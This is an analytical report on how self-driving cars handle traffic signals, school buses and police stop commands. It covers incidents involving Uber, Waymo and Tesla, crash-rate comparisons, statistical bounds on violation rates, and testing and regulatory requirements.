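The system that brakes needlessly once every 28 hours makes 50 decisions in a five-second run. If its false alarms occur at random, the chance of one during the run is 50 in a million, or 0.005%. Even a hundred runs would almost certainly include no false alarms.

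The test conditions also exclude several situations that might cause false alarms. Testers may not drive the car under bridges or overhead signs, in rain or fog, or towards or away from a low sun. They must keep other vehicles and objects at least 7.4 m from the car's path, apart from those the test requires. Neither scene includes a cyclist beside the car or a motorcyclist behind it, so the tests would not reveal the faults that Zoox corrected.

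The standard has much more thorough tests for missed hazards than for braking without cause. It includes three kinds of scene with a vehicle ahead and six with a pedestrian, most of them run at a range of speeds and some in the dark. A manufacturer whose cars fail in the dark could pass by making the system brake on weaker evidence. This would probably cause more needless braking on real roads, but to pass, the cars would only have to avoid it at the steel plate and between the parked cars.

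More scenes would help, especially if testers chose some of them from complaints and did not announce them in advance. Manufacturers should also measure the rate of unneeded braking in ordinary traffic, which is feasible because such braking is much more common than fatal crashes. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes without cause less than once per 1,000 hours, a manufacturer needs 3,000 hours of driving with no such braking. A hundred cars could complete this in 30 hours each.

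Those hours would have to include bridges, low sun, roadworks and dense city traffic in realistic proportions, and reviewers would have to judge whether each hard stop was necessary. The hours would also have to include green lights, because neither false-activation scene contains a traffic signal, and a car that stopped at every green light could still pass both.

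## Incidents involving driverless cars at signals and stop commands

A driverless car has no one at the wheel to intervene if it fails to stop at a red light or stops needlessly. Evidence of these errors comes mostly from bystanders' videos, city records and the operator's account, which sometimes conflict.

### Uber in San Francisco

The first well-known case involved a test car with a safety driver. On 14 December 2016, the day Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, a taxi's dashboard camera recorded one of Uber's Volvos driving through a red light at a pedestrian crossing. Uber blamed human error and said it had suspended the driver.

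In February 2017, the New York Times reported a different cause, citing two Uber employees and internal documents. It said the car had been driving itself and that the mapping software in Uber's cars had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the San Francisco area. On this account, the car failed to detect the signal and the driver then did not brake in time. Uber had blamed only the driver in its statement, which gave the public no reason to ask about other lights.

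A week after the incident, California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars because the company had no testing permit. This ended the trial too soon to show whether the cars would have run the same lights again.

### A dim signal in Dallas

In May 2026, a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo robotaxi entering a busy intersection on red and crossing through traffic. Dallas Express' *Waymo Self-Driving Car Red Light Violation Caught On Camera In Dallas* (2026) reports that other drivers avoided a crash and nobody was hurt. A Reddit user wrote that the car had kept creeping into the intersection before it ran the light.

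Waymo said the signal appeared "heavily dimmed" from the right-hand left-turn lane, so the software probably misread the lamp. The creeping suggests that it classified the dim red lamp as unlit, although Waymo's statement does not mention this. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the car would then stop, edge forward and cross when it appeared to be its turn. This is correct in a power cut, when drivers on the other road also have to stop, but at a working signal the cross traffic may have a green light and no reason to expect the car.

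The video cannot confirm this, because the car might instead have followed another lane's light. Only Waymo's log would show which happened. If the lamp was faulty, the city could replace it. If the software's brightness threshold was too high, Waymo could lower it, but its cars might then mistake sunlight reflected in an unlit signal for a red light and wait.

Waymo said it was taking steps to address the issue but did not describe them. Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel* also covers the case, and neither article mentions a second violation at the intersection. Dallas has no public record of incidents involving self-driving cars, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the error did not recur.

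### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many cars also stopped and stayed where they were, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo (2026) filed figures for noon to 11 pm with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. In the affected area, 829 of its cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is the number of stops.

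Some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been at most about 23 long stops for every 100 dark signals the cars crossed. In most cases, the cars recognised the dark signals and applied the right rule.

Waymo's cars sometimes failed at dark signals because they requested confirmation from remote assistance that they could proceed, then waited until someone answered. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The table combines Waymo's account with the city's, from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

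| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | City |
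| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems | City |

The reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, probably because its cars were still on the road. Waymo let passengers finish their trips, and the empty cars still had to cross dark intersections to park or return to a depot.

### How cautious checks stopped a fleet

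Requesting confirmation seems sensible for a single car because it takes a few seconds and might prevent a crash. However, the delay changes when hundreds of cars request confirmation at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars are on the road and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every 100 minutes, so the staff receive 8 a minute and can answer almost immediately. The requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van on one street and roadworks on another, so the rate rarely rises far above 8 a minute.

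A power cut gives all the cars the same reason to request help. If each of the 800 cars now makes one request for every 32 minutes of driving, the staff at first receive 25 requests a minute, only 25% more than the 20 they can answer. The queue still grows until about 160 cars, a fifth of the fleet, are standing still, each for about eight minutes. It then stops growing because each car waits 8 minutes for every 32 it drives, which reduces requests to 20 a minute.

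The real queue may have been worse, because stopped cars block other cars. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. If staff first answer the request from the last car in a line like this, that car still cannot move, and the scene may have changed by the time it can. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He adds that a jam may be difficult to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

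To find this problem, a tester would have to simulate the whole fleet and the remote staff together. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed it, because a member of staff would have been free to answer.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. A management failure explains the shortage of answers, but the cars' software also contributed by making them wait in the road until an answer came. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as Level 4.

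The stops caused harm that a count of crashes would not measure. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

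### Waymo's response to the power cut

Waymo was slow to disclose the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in early January a Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company published the number three weeks later. It knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but the city had records of at least four such incidents.

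Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the invented example, halving the requests would reduce them to 12.5 a minute, and no lasting queue would form. But some signals in a marked region will still be working, and fewer checks mean fewer chances to correct a car that mistakes a dim red light for a dark signal, as may have happened in Dallas.

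Waymo has about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars, according to KQED. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its ability to add staff in an emergency but would not say how many it could add. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), said the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. CPUC staff later asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May (CPUC, 2026).

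The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when San Francisco dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. Only another large power cut or a realistic exercise would show whether the other changes are enough.

### Cars that stopped for school buses and then passed them

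When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Drivers must then stop and stay stopped, in both directions on most undivided roads. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) states that the car crossed in front of the bus, near children getting off, then passed the extended stop arm on the other side.

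The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more cases. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) gives a total of 20 by early January, and two more followed that month.

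Waymo explained the cause in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After this change, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could wrongly determine that the car was in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road.

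The car had therefore recognised a real critical situation, the children's bus, and then responded to a spurious one, the bus it was supposedly obstructing. Better detection of stop arms would not have prevented the error. The Teslas that stopped at red lights and then drove on may have had a similar problem, but the published records do not include the cause.

Waymo identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

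The Austin district said that five incidents in November happened after Waymo issued an update (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The rollout took 12 days, so some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools during arrival and dismissal until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

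### The remote agent who answered "No"

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A Waymo without passengers was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of a street in Austin. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed. Five of the six vehicles that passed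 the bus had human drivers. There was no crash.

Shepardson reports that the other cars' behaviour prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that one caused the other or explain the agent's answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, misunderstood the question, or taken the passing cars as a sign that the signals were off. Video of what the agent saw would help to distinguish these explanations. NHTSA had already requested such video in its letter about the earlier incidents, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

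The car's first response was correct, and remote assistance talked it out of that response. A calculation shows why one answer should not have been enough. Suppose the car's software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

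If agents are right 99% of the time, the chance that the bus is loading children is still 8%. They would have to be right 99.9% of the time to bring it below 1%. Both figures assume that the agents' errors are independent of the car's. Passing a bus that has even an 8% chance of loading children is a bad choice when waiting usually takes a minute or so.

A safer design would treat the agent's answer as one piece of evidence. If the software had strong evidence of active signals, the car could stay where it was and ask a second agent. It would also need a way to move on, or it could wait indefinitely beside a parked bus whose signals were off. The calculation applies only if the software was fairly confident, and the NTSB has not published what the car had detected.

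During the power cut, remote staff answered too slowly and cars stood still. But if an operator presses its staff to answer faster, they may make more mistakes like the one that sent this car past the bus.

The November update could not have prevented this error, because it changed how the software weighs obstruction, not how the car uses an agent's answer. The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary, and the board has not yet published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

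### Whether the school bus recall worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal.

This proves that cars continued to pass school buses after the update, but not that the update had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the update covers much of a school year. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 25 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 2.8. The real numbers are not public, and NHTSA marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

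Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That would be an improvement, although schools were closed for part of the period and a car can pass a bus without being cited.

### Stop commands from police and firefighters

A police officer or firefighter can order traffic to stop where there is no signal or stop line. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol slowed and then stopped traffic behind its patrol cars on a freeway near San Francisco while officers cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video in which a Waymo edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap with their cars, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane.

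The car may not have recognised the patrol cars as police vehicles, or it may have recognised them but treated them as an obstacle to drive around rather than as a command to stop. Its hesitation fits either explanation. Because the officers blocked it, nobody knows whether it would have driven through. Potter reports no explanation from Waymo and no change to its software. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with the company before or after the incident.

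Police in Austin have reported similar incidents, in which Waymos did not obey officers' hand signals and drove around barricades into closed construction zones, according to Dallas Express. In a letter of 8 July, four months before the freeway incident, NHTSA (2026) had told developers of driverless cars that it saw a clear pattern of the cars interfering with emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights.

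The letter calls this a "functional insufficiency", which in vehicle engineering means that a system is inadequate for the situation even though nothing in it has broken. A developer therefore can't answer the complaint by showing that the software worked as designed. The letter also rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and threatened enforcement against those that did not address significant safety concerns. The letter does not give the number of incidents or name any company.

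San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a stopped driverless car with hand signals. If this fails, they try to reach the company through the car's speaker and microphone. If staff cannot move the car remotely, a firefighter may have to drive it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

Electronic messages do not always work either. During the power cut, the city messaged operators twice, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, to avoid the area of a fire. At 5:43 pm, dispatchers had to call Waymo because one of its cars was blocking the street, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. City officials later asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software, but the company's representative could not commit to that at the March hearing.

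### What single cases can establish

One well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible. The Dallas video, for example, disproves any claim that Waymo's cars never run red lights. With the operator's logs, an incident can also show how the failure happened, as Waymo's recall report did for the school bus incidents. But Uber's first statement is a reason to check an operator's account against the records.

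Single cases cannot show how often a failure happens, partly because some places detect far more failures than others. Koopman points out that Austin produced most of the school bus reports because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, someone had to see the car and report it. A city may have no reports because it has no cameras. Detection also differed widely during the power cut, when the city identified 42 incidents while Waymo's cars logged 1,593 long stops over roughly the same hours.

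As with the Tesla reports, calculating a rate requires the number of encounters. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall report fall within about seven weeks, or about 14 million miles of driving. That would be one citation per 1,200 encounters if a car met a stopped school bus once every 1,000 miles, or one per 120 if it met one every 10,000 miles. Citations miss some violations, so the true rate of passing buses would be higher either way.

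Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but its report includes no figures. To test either assessment, investigators need the number of encounters with school buses. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each car.

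## From test results to a decision to deploy

Before a company puts a self-driving car on the road, someone has to decide whether its errors are rare enough. Crash statistics help, but they measure harm, and a car can run many red lights without hitting anything.

### Crash rates of Waymo's cars

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of police-reported crashes of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles that caused an injury (95% confidence interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76–98%).

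Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

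If the benchmark of 404 crashes is exact, chance variation in the 15 crashes gives an interval of about 94–98% for the reduction. Waymo raised the benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark falls to about 275 and the reduction is still about 95%.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the 15 crashes include any in which a human ran a red light and hit a Waymo. Waymo's cars can't often be driving into cross traffic on red, because there are so few injury crashes at intersections. The figures are poor evidence of how often the cars run red lights on empty streets.

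An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and kept only those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. This estimate is based on 64 crashes and has an interval of roughly 59–75%, assuming the benchmark and the researchers' judgements are correct. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

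Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. If the cars often stopped dangerously for no reason, they would probably be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. However, if a Waymo stops at a green light for no reason, the driver behind may brake in time and then be hit by a third car. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and police data leave out the equivalent crashes for human drivers.

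Empty cars make the injury figures for driverless cars look better. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it, and that this explains about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in Waymo's crash rate, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with a deployed airbag also fell by 82%.

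Jang's main comparison is of the share of crashes that belong to each type. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA, including those that don't publish their mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, had less than half the share among driverless crashes that they had among human ones. A language model sorted the crashes by type from the companies' own descriptions, and the federal data can't be used to check directly how accurately it identified this type. Shares also don't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

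### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. These rates differ by a factor of eight. In 2025, Tesla's executives had claimed a factor of ten.

Kirkham and Levy (2026) examined these claims for Reuters and found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with all American crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation with airbag crashes on both sides, the factor fell from ten to about three. He warned that, because of other flaws, even this result does not show that FSD is three times safer.

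One flaw in the comparison is that Teslas are newer, averaging 4.1 years old against 12.8 for American vehicles. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and other safety features. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman calls Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery", and two senators wrote in a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla.

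Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, Tesla acknowledges that its method requires assumptions, some of which may make the American average look higher or lower than it is, but it still maintains that FSD improves safety.

Tesla has better evidence in *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators. It is named after a provision of EU law that lets a manufacturer seek approval for technology that existing rules don't allow, if it shows that the technology is at least as safe. The dossier compares FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on, which largely removes the problem of vehicle age. The rates below are major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

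| Type of road | FSD (95% interval) | Manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 (0.099–0.139) | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 0.144 (0.096–0.207) | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 (0.327–0.447) | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local street | 0.597 (0.441–0.789) | 0.999 | −40% |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference, but drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges it could not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the scene. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, and that on urban collectors there are 0.4 collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 4 in hard ones. If a tenth of manual driving is in hard conditions, the manual rate is 0.76. If drivers always switch FSD off when conditions get hard, the FSD rate is 0.4, and the whole difference comes from their choices. Drivers are unlikely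 to be so consistent, so FSD may account for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these data.

These rates also describe FSD together with a driver who corrects it. Tesla's robotaxis are a closer test of the software. Fortune (2026) reports that they had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles. This comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because federal crash reports can include slight contacts that the benchmark leaves out, and because city driving produces more collisions per mile than highway driving.

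### How a safe fleet can have a repeatable fault

A fleet can crash much less often than human drivers and still fail repeatedly at one kind of signal if it rarely encounters that kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's 271 million miles included 400 million approaches to red lights, and that in one of every 100,000 approaches the lamp was badly dimmed, as Waymo says it was in Dallas. If the cars ran the light in one in ten of those cases, they would have committed 400 violations. If one violation in 50 injured someone, the fault would have caused eight injury crashes.

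All eight could be among the 15 that Waymo recorded at intersections, and the total would still be 96% below the human benchmark. But someone living beside such a signal would see the car run one red light in ten.

Pooling software versions hides faults in the same way. Waymo combines all its releases in the comparison because smaller groups would give less certain results. If the newest release had driven 5% of the miles and tripled the rate of injury crashes at intersections, the expected total of these crashes would rise only from 15 to 16.5. Some faults don't appear in crash statistics. When Waymo recalled its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses, it knew of no collisions.

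Before each release, Waymo decides whether the car is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo says that its crash comparison does not establish whether a car is safe enough.

### How many clean approaches are enough

Suppose a car runs a red light with probability p on each approach, and that approaches are independent. The probability of no violations in n approaches is

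(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If the probability of a violation on each approach is p, the probability of observing none in n independent approaches falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who observes no violations in n approaches can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate. For example, 3,000 approaches without a violation give a bound of only about 1 in 1,000. If any violations occur, the tester needs more approaches to establish the same bound.

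| Violations observed | Upper bound on the rate | Approaches needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 | To show less than 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |

Running 1 in 1,000 red lights is far too high a rate for a large fleet. If 3,000 cars each meet 100 red lights a day, they would run 300 daily. To show that the whole fleet runs less than one a day, a tester needs 900,000 approaches to red lights without a car running any of them. A hundred test cars would take 90 days to collect these, and the full fleet would take three days.

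*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that showing tolerable accident rates would take so much accident-free driving that people commonly consider it unaffordable. Companies therefore often begin with a few cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. But a car that mistakes a red light for a green one will record its crossing as correct. To count violations during this stage, the company needs a separate record of the light, for example from the city's signal controller.

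#### Approaches and miles

On real roads, as in simulation, a rate per mile depends on how many signals the car meets. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways. If drivers used the same FSD software for twice as many highway miles and the same number of city miles, red-light violations per mile would fall by almost 40%, but violations per red light approached would stay the same.

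#### Repeated runs at the same signals

The 3/n rule fails if approaches are not independent. A car that passes one intersection correctly 3,000 times has shown that it can handle that intersection in those conditions. If success depends on whether the car can read a particular signal at all, the test has sampled only one signal. If the car instead makes 100 runs at each of 30 randomly chosen intersections without a violation, the total is still 3,000 approaches, but the car could still fail every time at up to 10% of all intersections.

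In Tesla's European tests, for example, cars with a safety driver made 611 runs on fixed routes in six cities. The dossier reports 34,024 traffic-light tests, or about 56 per run, so the tests probably covered only around 300 different lights. The driver had to intervene in 846 tests (2.5%). Tesla's 95% interval for this rate, 2.3–2.7%, treats the tests as independent, although many were repeat tests of the same lights.

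Statisticians correct for repeated tests at the same light by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per light and ρ is the correlation between results at the same light. With m = 113 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the 34,024 tests are equivalent to about 5,200 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 2.1–2.9%. The failures do seem to cluster, since Tesla's daytime results come in six groups, apparently one per city, with failure rates from 0.6% to 4.1%.

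Tesla says that it had not trained FSD on these routes and that none of the failures was safety-critical. It doesn't say how many were missed red lights and how many were false stops. Regardless of the split, a driver had to step in at about one light in 40, which is too often for a car with no driver.

#### The human rate

The hourly counts that IIHS cites come to about three human violations an hour at busy intersections. If such an intersection handles 2,000 cars an hour and half of them arrive on red (both figures are assumptions), human drivers run roughly one red light in 330. A tester could show that a car does better than this with about 1,000 approaches on red without a violation.

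That standard is too easy because some human violations involve entering a fraction of a second late, before the cross traffic moves, whereas a self-driving car that misreads the signal may enter in the middle of the red. A fair comparison would count only crossings more than, say, a second after the light turns red, for both human drivers and self-driving cars. It would also leave out cars that had to stop behind another car, since they could not have run the light.

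### What a release test should report

A release test should measure the rates of missed and spurious safety-critical situations on the same software, since a change that lowers one can raise the other. In their June 2026 letter, the senators urge NHTSA to collect evidence of both errors from cars already on the road. The data would include traffic violations and sudden or unplanned stops, along with miles driven, road type and operating conditions.

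The rates should also be broken down by type of signal, lighting and manoeuvre. The invented results below show why.

| Situation | Red approaches | Overshoots | Upper bound | Clear green approaches | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, day | 300,000 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60 |
| Left turn with an arrow, day | 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 |
| Left turn with an arrow, low sun | 3,000 | 2 | 1 in 480 | 3,000 | 30 |
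| Temporary signal, night | 300 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 |

The car overshot only twice in 333,300 approaches, but both overshoots happened on left turns in low sun, where false stops are also 50 times as common as on ordinary daytime approaches. The car may have trouble detecting the arrow. The lack of violations at temporary signals is weak evidence of safety, because 300 approaches are too few to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 100. Testers should therefore seek out rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur in ordinary driving.

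To compare two releases, someone has to decide how many false stops are as bad as one overshoot. Developers already use such ratios without stating them. For example, the scoring formula in version 2 of NAVSIM implies a ratio of about seven. A company should publish its ratio before the test, because afterwards it could choose one that favours the release it wants to ship. The company could also set separate ratios for a car that stops half a metre past the line and one that drives into cross traffic.

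After every software update, the company should rerun the situations in which earlier versions failed. Former Tesla employees told Kirkham and Levy that each FSD update improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse. One said the distance between driver interventions went "up and down like the stock market". A rerun should vary the scene, for example by moving the sun or using another intersection with the same layout, because the network may have learned the original scene and not the general rule. Four former employees also said that Tesla had mapped routes and trained the software on specific hazards before public demonstrations. Good results on those routes would be weak evidence of how well the software drives on other streets.

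Testers should count every intervention by a safety driver as a failure, as Tesla does on its fixed routes, because ordinary drivers often react too late. For a driverless car, they should report how often it requests help from remote staff at signals, and what it does if nobody answers or the answer is wrong. A company could then set a limit on requests that is low enough for its staff to handle them even when many cars need help at once.

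Outsiders can run some of these tests. Liu and colleagues argue for third-party testing before widespread deployment and tried their method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. Autoware passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known were a problem for the system. Outside testing can therefore identify a clearly unready system, but a single rare fault in a commercial system would be much harder to find.

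Testing also has to continue after release. After the Dallas incident, Neel Bhatt, a researcher at the University of Texas, discussed on television how to certify self-driving cars. The Center for Autonomy's *Fox 4 KDFW News Feature* (2026) stresses continuous monitoring. IIHS also supports continuous monitoring, but says the federal reporting system isn't good enough for it because sorting the reports by hand takes too long and most companies don't publish their mileage.

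### The case against strict limits

Delaying deployment can lead to more deaths if the new system is safer than the drivers it would replace. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled deploying cars only slightly safer than humans and waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early deployment prevented more harm. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77. At those rates, if a strict rule delayed 100 million miles of Waymo's driving and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 310 more injury crashes.

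A strict rule can also reject a very good car by chance. Suppose a regulator divides signal approaches into 72 situations and requires 3,000 clean approaches in each. A car with a true violation rate of 1 in 30,000 is 30 times better than the 1 in 1,000 that the test is meant to establish. It still has a 9.5% chance of at least one violation over the 3,000 approaches in any one situation, so it will almost certainly fail at least one of the 72.

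These reasons count against a rule that blocks a whole fleet after one violation, but they are weaker support for releasing a car with a known fault. If a car fails only at left-turn arrows in low sun, the company can route it around those turns at those hours and let it drive everywhere else. A single violation can lead to more testing of that situation before anyone decides whether to restrict the car. The argument against delaying deployment also depends on evidence that the system is safer than human drivers. Waymo has this evidence for injury crashes in the cities where it operates, though it says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths. A company with a new system does not yet have this evidence.

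### What the law requires

American federal law doesn't require a company to prove to NHTSA that a self-driving car obeys signals before selling or operating it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The standard for automatic emergency braking will include two tests for unneeded braking, but neither involves a traffic signal.

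The Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. According to the senators' letter, they don't have to report their mileage, the number of vehicles they operate, traffic violations or sudden stops that cause no crash. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not as a way to compare companies.

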